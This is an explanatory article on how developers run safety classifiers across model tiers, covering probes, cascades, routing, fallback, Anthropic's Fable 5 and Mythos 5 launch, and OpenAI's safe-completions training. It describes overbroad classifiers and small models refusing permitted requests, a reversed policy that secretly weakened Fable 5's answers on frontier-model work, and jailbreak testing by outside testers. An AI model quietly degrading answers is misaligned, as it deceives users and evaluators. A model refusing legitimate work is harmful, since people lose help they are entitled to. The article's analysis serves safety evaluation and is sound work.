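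Published latencies are hard to apply to a particular system. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that 95% of checks with its guard model finish within 274.6 milliseconds, close to the 0.3 seconds in the example. It gives neither the hardware nor the length of the texts, and a request of 20,000 tokens takes much longer to process than one of 20. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) names its hardware, a single NVIDIA H200 processor, but gives latencies only in charts. Developers should measure both the average delay and the delay of the slowest few percent of checks on their own machines and traffic.

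### How Anthropic reduced the cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) compares four successive systems that Anthropic built to detect weapons-related misuse. In the cost column, the older pair of input and output classifiers equals 100. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in substantial detail.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
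|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The exchange classifier increased the computing required by half because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had read the answers. The next two systems were designed to keep its better security with less computing.

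**The cascade.** In the third system, a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier costs about a third as much per token as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If the large classifier's cost per token is 1, the average cost is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade caused only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. The researchers also used newer models and more efficient software, and they credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction.

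A cascade can tolerate a first stage that flags a lot of harmless text, because the second stage checks everything flagged. The first stage flagged 10% of traffic. Refusing all of it would have been intolerable, but the second stage cleared nearly everything, and the system refused only 0.036% of traffic. Missed violations are more serious because the second stage doesn't check text that the first stage lets through. If the first stage flags 98% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade's recall is 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

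**The probe.** After the cascade, most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced it with an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model has to calculate these anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

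probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

Here W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the calculation takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

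The difficult part is training. The label applies to a complete exchange, but the probe, like Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, has to score it token by token. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens and, to avoid the older classifier's uncertainty about polite openings, give each position a weight in training:

weight of a position = exp(average logit there) / (sum of the same quantity over all positions)

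Suppose a harmful answer has two positions, a friendly opening with a logit of −3 and a list of instructions with a logit of 2. The opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the instructions get 99.3%, so training barely penalizes the probe for correctly rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm. This weighting suits a system that stops an answer the first time the score gets too high. Averaging also keeps one odd token from causing a block.

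The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the Haiku-based one on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe used every layer, and more often when it used fewer. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, which is one reason to have a second stage.

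In the production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. The correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku-based classifier's was weaker than the correlation between the two text-reading classifiers' scores.

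The second stage uses almost all of the remaining compute. In the earlier cascade, it processed 10% of traffic and accounted for 23% of 27.8, or about 6.4 on the table's scale. At 5.5% of traffic, it would use 3.5, which is the published figure for the whole production system.

The gains in accuracy are less clear than the reduction in computation. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from its 2025 system, which had added 0.38 percentage points of refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Compared with the later version of the older design in the table, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Finding only one vulnerability in the final system doesn't establish that it is the most secure either. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average in the same number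 of queries, and one or none about half the time. The results do support the claim that Anthropic cut computation by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of security.

### What the percentages mean for each tier

The 3.5 in the table means 3.5% of the compute used by the older classifiers, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. The exchange classifier's 150 is likewise relative to the older classifiers, so it doesn't mean that this classifier used more compute than the protected model. Anthropic gives one figure relative to a protected model, an overhead of about 1% if the production system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is the most favorable comparison because Opus is the largest and most expensive tier. The system ran on traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, for which the percentage would be higher.

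The following calculation shows how much higher the classifier's computing overhead could be on a small tier. It applies the cascade's and the production system's proportions to an 8B guard model, again by parameter count.

| Design | Added to a 405B model | Added to a 70B model | Added to an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model reads everything | 2.0% | 11% | 100% |
| Cascade with a first stage a third as large, 10% escalated | 0.9% | 5.0% | 43% |
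| Probe as first stage, 5.5% escalated | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The relative overhead is still about 50 times as high on the small tier as on the flagship, because both use the same second stage. With the probe, though, the small tier's overhead is only 5.5%. The probe itself adds negligible overhead on every tier, since a smaller model usually has fewer layers and activations and so needs a smaller probe.

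These designs would probably need more computing under a complete content policy. Anthropic's classifiers screen for one group of weapons, which most conversations don't involve. A first stage that also had to detect harassment, fraud and burglary would escalate more traffic. If it escalated 20% of traffic, the probe-based design would add 20% to the 8B model's computing.

Google has developed a similar design for its Gemini models. *Exstill* summarizes work by Kramár and colleagues (2026) in which a probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general model, and the combination outperforms Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of average traffic to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of it, so these numbers are hard to reconcile unless the escalated texts are unusually short. According to the summary, the hardest part was getting probes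 that worked on short inputs to work on long ones. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also cites earlier work in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy and cost little more than the probe alone.

### The cheapest classifier isn't shared

A probe's weights apply to only one model's activations. Another tier usually has a different number of layers and activations, so the list of weights is the wrong length. Even if two tiers had the same shape, separate training would give their activations different meanings. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in production. A developer with three tiers needs three probes and has to train a new one whenever it replaces a model.

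Training a probe takes fairly little data and compute. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training data, and more didn't help. They could also train several versions of a probe at once, because calculating the protected model's activations takes far more compute than adjusting the probe. The larger problem is that each probe makes different mistakes, which brings back some of the inconsistency that a shared classifier was supposed to remove.

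Suppose the flagship's probe escalates 98% of violations and the small tier's probe escalates 90%. The shared second stage catches 95% of the violations it receives, so overall recall is 93.1% on the flagship and 85.5% on the small tier. If the two tiers start with violation rates of 2% and 8%, as in the earlier examples, they end at 0.14% and 1.16%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1, but the small tier violates the policy more than eight times as often as the flagship, up from four times.

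In Anthropic's design, even the second stage depends partly on the model tier. Every tier could use the same Haiku-based classifier, but the final score gives a weight of 0.55 to the tier's own probe, so two tiers could produce an identical exchange and get different decisions. A developer could avoid this by using the probe only to choose which exchanges to escalate and leaving the decision to the shared classifier, but would lose the accuracy gained by combining the two.

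A developer can make the probes behave more alike by having one larger text-reading classifier score exchanges from all its tiers, then training every probe to match those scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to match such a classifier's scores, which worked about as well as using the original labels. The tiers would then share a written policy, training labels and a second-stage classifier, and differ only in their probes. In the case of the landlord who wants to open his tenant's lock, every probe would have learned from the same judgments about what counts as an occupied home. The developer would still have to measure each probe's recall separately, because a small model's activations may not distinguish the landlord from a locked-out resident as well as the flagship's do.

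The alternative is a shared cascade whose first stage reads text. In the calculation above, this adds 43% to the computing for the 8B model, compared with 5.5% for the probe. On the 405B model the difference is less than one percentage point. Sharing the first stage is therefore affordable on the flagship but expensive on the small tier, where the developer has the strongest financial reason to switch to a probe. A customer who buys access to a model through an API has to use a text-reading classifier, because a probe needs the model's activations.

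*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds the whole cascade from probes. The first is a linear probe, which adds up weighted activations. If its result is uncertain, later probes also use products of activations, which can capture combinations that a sum misses. On a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, this cascade often performed as well as running the full set of probes every time, while using little more computing than the linear probe alone. This would solve the computing problem on a small tier, but the tiers could share only the classifier's policy and training data.

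### Savings that keep the classifier shared

SafeRoute reduces the computation needed to classify text by choosing between a small and a large guard model. Lee and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard 3 1B is usually right, and that the 8B version is right where the 1B version is wrong on only a small share of all texts. In one such case, a user asked for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small model labeled the exchange harmful, and the large one correctly labeled it safe.

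The researchers trained a small network, the router, to recognize inputs that the small guard model gets wrong and the large one gets right. A perfect router would have sent only 5.09% of one test set to the large guard model and reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small model alone and 0.71 for the large one. It would beat both because the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Based on parameter count, this setup would need about 18% of the computing required to run the large 8B model on every input.

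No real router can achieve the ten-point improvement in F1, because it would have to know the correct labels in advance. Across six test sets, SafeRoute picked out the cases that needed the large guard model with an average F1 of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The best simpler method, which calls the large model whenever the small one is uncertain, scored 0.35. With SafeRoute, the two guard models together were about as accurate as the large one alone and caused less delay than the simpler methods. The realistic benefit is therefore less computation at similar accuracy.

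SafeRoute's router uses the activations of the small guard model rather than the protected model's, so one router works for every tier. To catch mistakes in both directions, it can send a text to the large guard model whether the small one classified it as safe or unsafe, whereas an ordinary cascade passes on only what the first stage flags. Lee and colleagues warn that the router depends heavily on its training data, so a developer with an unusual policy would have to train its own.

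Quantization reduces the memory and time a guard model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Wang and Li applied it to a guard model with 14 billion parameters. They report that it cut latency by a factor of 3.7 and memory by a factor of 4.2, and kept over 98% of the accuracy on their benchmarks. The quantized model takes 274.6 milliseconds on the slowest checks, so the original would have taken about one second if the same factor applied to them. They describe the result as a model of 3.3 billion parameters, but quantization doesn't remove parameters, and the number seems to be 14 billion divided by the saving in memory. These are the developer's own figures, and Wang works for the company behind OpenGuardrails. A developer that quantizes its shared classifier should recheck recall on each tier, since a small average loss could fall mostly on borderline cases.

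Finally, a developer can run a slow check without making the user wait. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select what its own Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs the assessment asynchronously while the user continues the conversation. OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

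Asynchronous review reduces delay, but it saves computing only if the developer reviews just a sample. It also does little to equalize the tiers in the exchange under review. If the distilled model gives the landlord a list of ways to open the lock, he may have read it before the classifier finishes. The small tier's violation rate on that request is then the same as with no classifier. For severe harms, where a single answer matters, a developer needs a check that can stop the text before the user sees it, and has to accept some delay on the tier that customers chose partly for its speed.

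## What happens after a flag, and which tiers get which classifiers

After a classifier flags an exchange, the developer still has to decide what the user receives. The system can send a fixed refusal, stop an answer partway, release a rewritten answer, pass the request to another model, or keep the exchange for a person to review. Two tiers with the same classifier can therefore treat the same flagged request differently. Developers also give their tiers different classifiers on purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

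### What the user gets instead

A fixed refusal makes the tiers most alike. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works in its API, the interface that customers' software uses. If a classifier blocks a request before the model writes anything, the API returns an empty answer, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The customer gets the same kind of response from Claude Opus 5.5 as from Claude Haiku 5.5. But a refusal replaces only the answers that the classifier flags, so the landlord could still get nothing from one tier and useful advice from another.

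Classifier refusals are also easier to count than refusals by the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, an answer blocked by a classifier carries a special status, while a model that decides to refuse sends ordinary text. A developer comparing tiers can therefore count classifier blocks automatically, but needs a person or another model to read the answers and find the model's own refusals.

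Stopping an answer partway is less uniform across tiers, because a fast tier shows more text before the classifier flags the answer. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the flagged turn before the conversation continues, because the same text will otherwise keep triggering refusals.

Rewriting a flagged answer could keep the permitted part. For the landlord, the system might delete the ways to open the lock and add the advice about notice. Flagged answers would become more alike if one model rewrote them for every tier, but if each tier rewrote its own, the differences between tiers would return and the new text would need another check.

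With fallback, the system sends a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it. This changes the arithmetic for violation rates, because the fallback model sometimes breaks the policy too. If an input classifier flags a share r of harmful requests, a tier's own violation rate is v and the fallback model's is w, then, assuming independent errors:

violation rate with fallback = v × (1 − r) + w × r

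In the earlier example, the small tier violates the policy on 8% of harmful requests and the flagship on 2%. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and sends them to a fallback model that violates the policy on 1% of them, the small tier's rate falls to 1.7% and the flagship's to 1.1%. Blocking the flagged requests would lower the rates to 0.8% and 0.2%. The gap is 0.6 points in both cases, but with fallback the small tier violates the policy about one and a half times as often as the flagship, instead of four times. Fallback makes the tiers more alike because the same model answers most harmful requests on both, but it allows more violations overall than blocking does. It also adds few false refusals, because when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, another model usually answers it.

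A customer can get an answer on one tier and an empty response on another even when the classifiers made the same decision, because fallback depends on the surrounding software. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to configure it. The API can automatically resend a flagged request for most of the models with these classifiers, but Haiku 5.5 customers have to build the retry into their own software. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal.

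After a flag, the API may also send later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to skip attempts that the classifier would probably block again. After a false alarm, though, the customer keeps getting the weaker model's answers to questions that the classifier might never have flagged.

Human review is usually too slow to decide whether a user sees a particular answer, but it can improve later decisions. Anthropic keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests and to identify false positives. Because the rule covers only the most capable models, Anthropic may have less data for correcting the classifier's mistakes on smaller tiers.

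### One policy at the gateway

A company that uses models from several developers can put the classifier in a gateway, a service that all its requests and answers pass through. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure's content filters and Google's Model Armor all offer this kind of filtering. The company chooses the categories and thresholds once and can apply them to a flagship model, a smaller tier or another developer's model, so a customer-support tool can change models without a new content policy.

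A gateway sets a minimum, and the models behind it can still be stricter. A request to Fable 5 through a gateway goes through the operator's classifier, then Anthropic's, then the model's own judgment. A request to a small model without a developer's classifier goes through only the operator's classifier and the model's own judgment. Treating every model alike also doesn't guarantee much protection. In the 2025 comparison by Kumar and colleagues, Azure's service caught almost none of the attacks.

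Even for the same model, the platform can change what happens after the developer's own classifier flags something. Anthropic offers automatic fallback on its own API and on one of its two Google Cloud services. On Bedrock, customers retry a refused request themselves. AWS documentation describes a token they can attach to the retry, within five minutes, to avoid paying twice for text already processed. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, so Anthropic limits which Bedrock customers can apply for looser classifiers.

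Updates can also reach platforms at different times. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* reports that a new version of the biology classifier went live in the company's own apps and API on August 6, 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". Until they did, two customers using the same tier on different platforms could get different decisions on the same biology question.

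The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used tool for evaluating models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect can retry refused Claude requests on another model and record which model answered. In the June 2026 version, Inspect ignored the fallback setting on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure. The same test of Fable 5 could therefore produce answers from a weaker model on Anthropic's API and refusals on a cloud platform.

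### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products with different safety policies. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations, mainly defenders of critical software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra classifiers. Most shared classifiers instead apply the same policy to several models.

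Anthropic gives the reason in the system card. In one test, a model has to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general release. Anthropic was also concerned about biology. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

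Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distill the model. When they flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. It also said it had made the classifiers overly broad to release Fable 5 sooner. In biology and chemistry, it designed them to send most requests to Opus 4.8, including many unrelated to weapons.

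According to the launch post, fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback. That figure is an average across all users in Anthropic's early data, so it is a poor guide to how often users in the affected fields see one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time for Fable 5 on a test called FrontierBench. A chart in DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Fallback rates for Fable 5 might therefore range from zero for someone planning holidays to nearly 100% for a security engineer.

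Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes one of the more obvious mistakes. The day after launch, a journalist there asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time he published the article, the model answered the question normally. Anthropic has since reported broader improvement in biology. As of September 2026, it counted biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It now charges for biology requests that a classifier refuses before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests refused at that point.

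In cybersecurity, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired so consistently. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Without classifiers, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 of the test's 16 progress markers, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. However, the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model may have done some useful work before the weaker one took over. In streamed answers, the fallback model also continues from the text the first model has already written.

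The separation between Fable and Mythos lasts only as long as the classifiers resist attack. In over 1,000 hours, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all prohibited cyber tasks. Testers at the UK AISI took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack out of the model, but couldn't yet reliably get a complete one.

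### The hidden restriction

At first, the most controversial safeguard limited Fable 5's answers instead of triggering a fallback. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, which Fable 5 still answered, but with what the system card called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Users would not see any sign of this. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026) and defended it as a way to avoid accelerating the actors most willing to violate its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

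AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Some critics feared academic researchers could no longer test the model properly. Others thought a developer willing to secretly weaken one kind of answer could do the same to other kinds.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company said in an apology quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

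Hidden degradation is the worst response to a flag when comparing tiers. A visible refusal shows that a rule stopped the answer, whereas a deliberately weakened answer looks like a lack of ability. A customer who compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on this work might wrongly conclude that the cheaper model was better at it. Neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate would reveal the weakening, because the model appears to comply.

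Visible fallback doesn't remove every measurement problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 benchmark score could therefore combine the work of two models. Testers evaluating the product should count Opus 4.8's answers, since customers receive them too, but measuring the model itself requires separating those answers out or getting access to Mythos 5.

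### Which tiers had classifiers in late 2026

Anthropic suspended both models and later restored them. By late 2026, it had dedicated classifiers on its large, mid-sized and small tiers, but the coverage varied. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the rules for the large tier. The small tier was the last to get classifiers. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Haiku 5.5, released in October, was the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* compares these safeguards with those on the other tiers.

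| Model | Cybersecurity classifier | Biology and chemistry classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Broadest; falls back to Opus 4.8 | Flags a large share of dual-use requests; falls back to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Flags higher-risk requests; falls back to Opus 4.8 | Similar to Fable 5's; falls back to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Flags higher-risk requests; falls back to Opus 4.8 | Similar to Opus 4.8's; no fallback |
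| Sonnet 5.5 | Stricter than Haiku 5.5's | Same as Opus 5's |
| Sonnet 5 | Similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Same as Opus 5's |
| Haiku 5.5 | Loosest of the recent models, but blocks penetration testing | Same as Opus 5's |

(Dual-use requests are those that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.)

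The classifiers for frontier model development are less common. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models have them, but Opus 5 doesn't. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning instead of falling back to another model.

OpenAI and Google are harder to place in such a table. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has safety classifiers, which according to thezvi never triggered on FrontierBench. OpenAI also uses small classifiers for biology and self-harm, and Google uses probes for Gemini, but these examples don't show which of the companies' smaller tiers have the same classifiers as the flagship.

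### Different rules on purpose

Anthropic's policy is to match the safeguards in each category to each model's capability. The case for this is strongest in cybersecurity. A request to exploit a browser flaw is much more dangerous if the model succeeds 88% of the time than if it succeeds 9%. A classifier strict enough for the more capable model would block many legitimate users of the weaker one for little benefit.

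Some of Anthropic's rules depend on what other models can do. When it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic said it wanted the model's cyber classifiers to block users from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but to let them find the ones those models can. A smaller tier that can't find the difficult vulnerabilities hardly needs that block. Which vulnerabilities should be blocked will also change as competitors improve, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

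The same document describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Two tiers could therefore have the same written policy but differ in strictness if the developer gave them different margins. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. On FrontierBench, the classifiers triggered 5% of the time for Opus 5 and 42% of the time for Fable 5.

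These differences are a choice rather than a technical necessity. For its public bug bounty, Anthropic put a close copy of Fable 5's cyber safeguards around Opus 4.8, using the same second-stage classifier and a new probe trained for Opus 4.8 on the same data. It could presumably have sold Opus 4.8 with those safeguards too, but then it would have had to send flagged requests from Fable 5 somewhere else.

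Customers have good reason to object, because they buy models from one product line under one usage policy but meet different rules when they change tiers. The rules don't always change in the direction customers expect. A toxicologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may find that the new model passes dual-use questions back to the old one. A penetration tester who upgrades from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 gets a better model that now blocks penetration testing. On Opus 5, the same tester's request would go to Opus 4.8, which might answer at least part of it, but on Haiku 5.5 the tester has to arrange a fallback.

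Capability doesn't explain every row of the table. Haiku 5.5 has the same biology safeguards as Opus 5, although it is much smaller. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as more capable than Sonnet 5 in cybersecurity, yet gives all three similar cyber safeguards. Anthropic seems to use a few levels of strictness rather than tailor the safeguards to each model, which makes the rules easier to maintain but leaves some smaller tiers with stricter classifiers than their abilities justify.

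Fallback partly resolves the objection. The toxicologist on Opus 5.5 gets Opus 5's answer, so the upgrade hasn't made the available help much worse, although the conversation stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back. In effect, Anthropic applies different rules to its tiers so that they give similar amounts of help on the most dangerous subjects. For example, an ordinary customer gets about the same help with an exploit from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 because their cyber classifiers are very different.

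This reasoning doesn't extend to a whole usage policy. A landlord would find a small model's list of ways to open a pin lock about as useful as a flagship's, so there is little reason to enforce the rule on burglary more strictly for one of them. For burglary, harassment or simple fraud, a shared classifier with one level of strictness makes more sense. Anthropic's API has a "general_harms" category for policy areas outside the specialized ones, and those are the areas where a developer could most reasonably promise customers the same treatment on every tier.

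Anthropic also deliberately varies safeguards by account. Through the Cyber Verification Program, security professionals can apply for reduced classifiers at three levels of access. Individual researchers can get only the lowest level, while organizations that want the highest go through a review in which the US government takes part. Anthropic also considers signals of an account's trustworthiness when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5. Two people using the same tier can therefore face different rules, so a comparison of tiers can mislead unless the tester uses the same kind of account throughout. Varying the rules by account makes sense for penetration testing, where the same request may be routine work or a crime depending on who sends it, but it makes the policy harder to describe as shared.

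### Models that other people run

All of these arrangements depend on the developer or a gateway controlling the traffic. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the person running it decides whether to use a classifier. Meta publishes Llama Guard separately from its Llama chat models, so an operator who installs only the chat model does not get Llama Guard.

Publishing weights can leave two copies of the same model with different safeguards. A company might serve its small tier through an API with a strict classifier and also publish the weights. API customers then get the shared policy, while anyone who downloads the model gets only the safeguards trained into it. If the developer relied on the classifier and put less effort into training refusals, the downloaded model will be less careful than you would expect from the API's violation rate.

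A responsible operator can restore much of the protection by adding an open guard model or sending all traffic through a gateway. Operators can also train a probe, or fall back to a second model if they run one. But each operator chooses its own policy, threshold and response to flags, and someone who wants the prohibited answers can omit all of these safeguards.

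## Which parts of a policy a classifier cannot enforce

A safety classifier's label can stop an answer or send the request to another model. Stopping the answer is enough to satisfy a rule such as "don't explain how to get into an occupied home". But a policy can also describe what a good answer contains, and blocking doesn't produce one. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, covers weapons and child abuse, but also honesty, writing style and the side effects of an agent's actions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi reads it as three specifications: an order of authority among instructions, rules for safety, and rules for performance. A shared classifier is mainly useful for enforcing the safety rules.

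### Refusals where the policy calls for an answer

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A structured plan complies with the Model Spec, but an answer that first asks the user to justify the business ethically violates it. Suppose the flagship model writes the plan, the mid-sized model asks for the justification first, and the small model refuses. A safety classifier should release all three responses, because none of them helps anyone do anything forbidden. The classifier can add refusals to a tier but cannot remove them, so the small model's user would still not get a plan.

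A developer could add a second classifier that detects unnecessary refusals and sends those requests to a more capable tier. If the flagship costs ten times as much per answer as the small tier, retrying 1% of requests adds 10% to the small tier's cost, and retrying 10% doubles it. The classifier would have to separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. Otherwise, everyone the small tier rightly refused would get a second attempt with a more capable model.

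### Partial answers

Many requests call for something between full help and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for the electrical details of a circuit that ignites fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications from the engineering version, but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. An output classifier could have blocked o3's answer, but it couldn't have replaced it with a partial answer like GPT-5's.

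OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with its safe-completions method. In the first stage, a model gets each training prompt with the written policy for that prompt's category, reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model on the reasoning and answers, with the policy text removed from the prompt. The examples contain three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives.

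The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to the landlord whose tenant changed the lock might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of ways to open the lock | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
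| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| An overview of locks that hints at this one's weak point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Notice, court orders and a locksmith afterwards | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A classifier that runs after training provides only something like the safety column, in which the bare refusal and the useful answer are equal.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the method. It replaced a test of whether the user was asking for instructions with a test of whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no detailed guidance. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

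Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions in two comparisons. The first was a controlled comparison of two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about wrongdoing. The second compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

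The average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Better evidence comes from outside reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Rated safe (refusal training, safe-completions) | Judged more helpful (refusal training, safe-completions) |
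|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a model similar to o4-mini | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

Safe-completions also made the remaining failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A classifier reduces the number of violations that reach the user, but it can't make the ones it misses less harmful.

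For a family of tiers, it matters whether small models learn this as well as large ones. Yuan and colleagues write that the method is especially well suited to stronger models, which would put small tiers at a disadvantage, but their figures are mixed. In the reviewers' judgments of helpfulness, the method's lead over refusal training was almost the same in both comparisons, at 23 and 24 points. On the biology prompts, though, the smaller model became more helpful without becoming safer, while GPT-5 Thinking was both more helpful and safer than o3. GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in much besides safety training, so the paper can't separate the effect of size. Isolating that effect would require comparing a flagship with its small version, both trained with the same data and reward.

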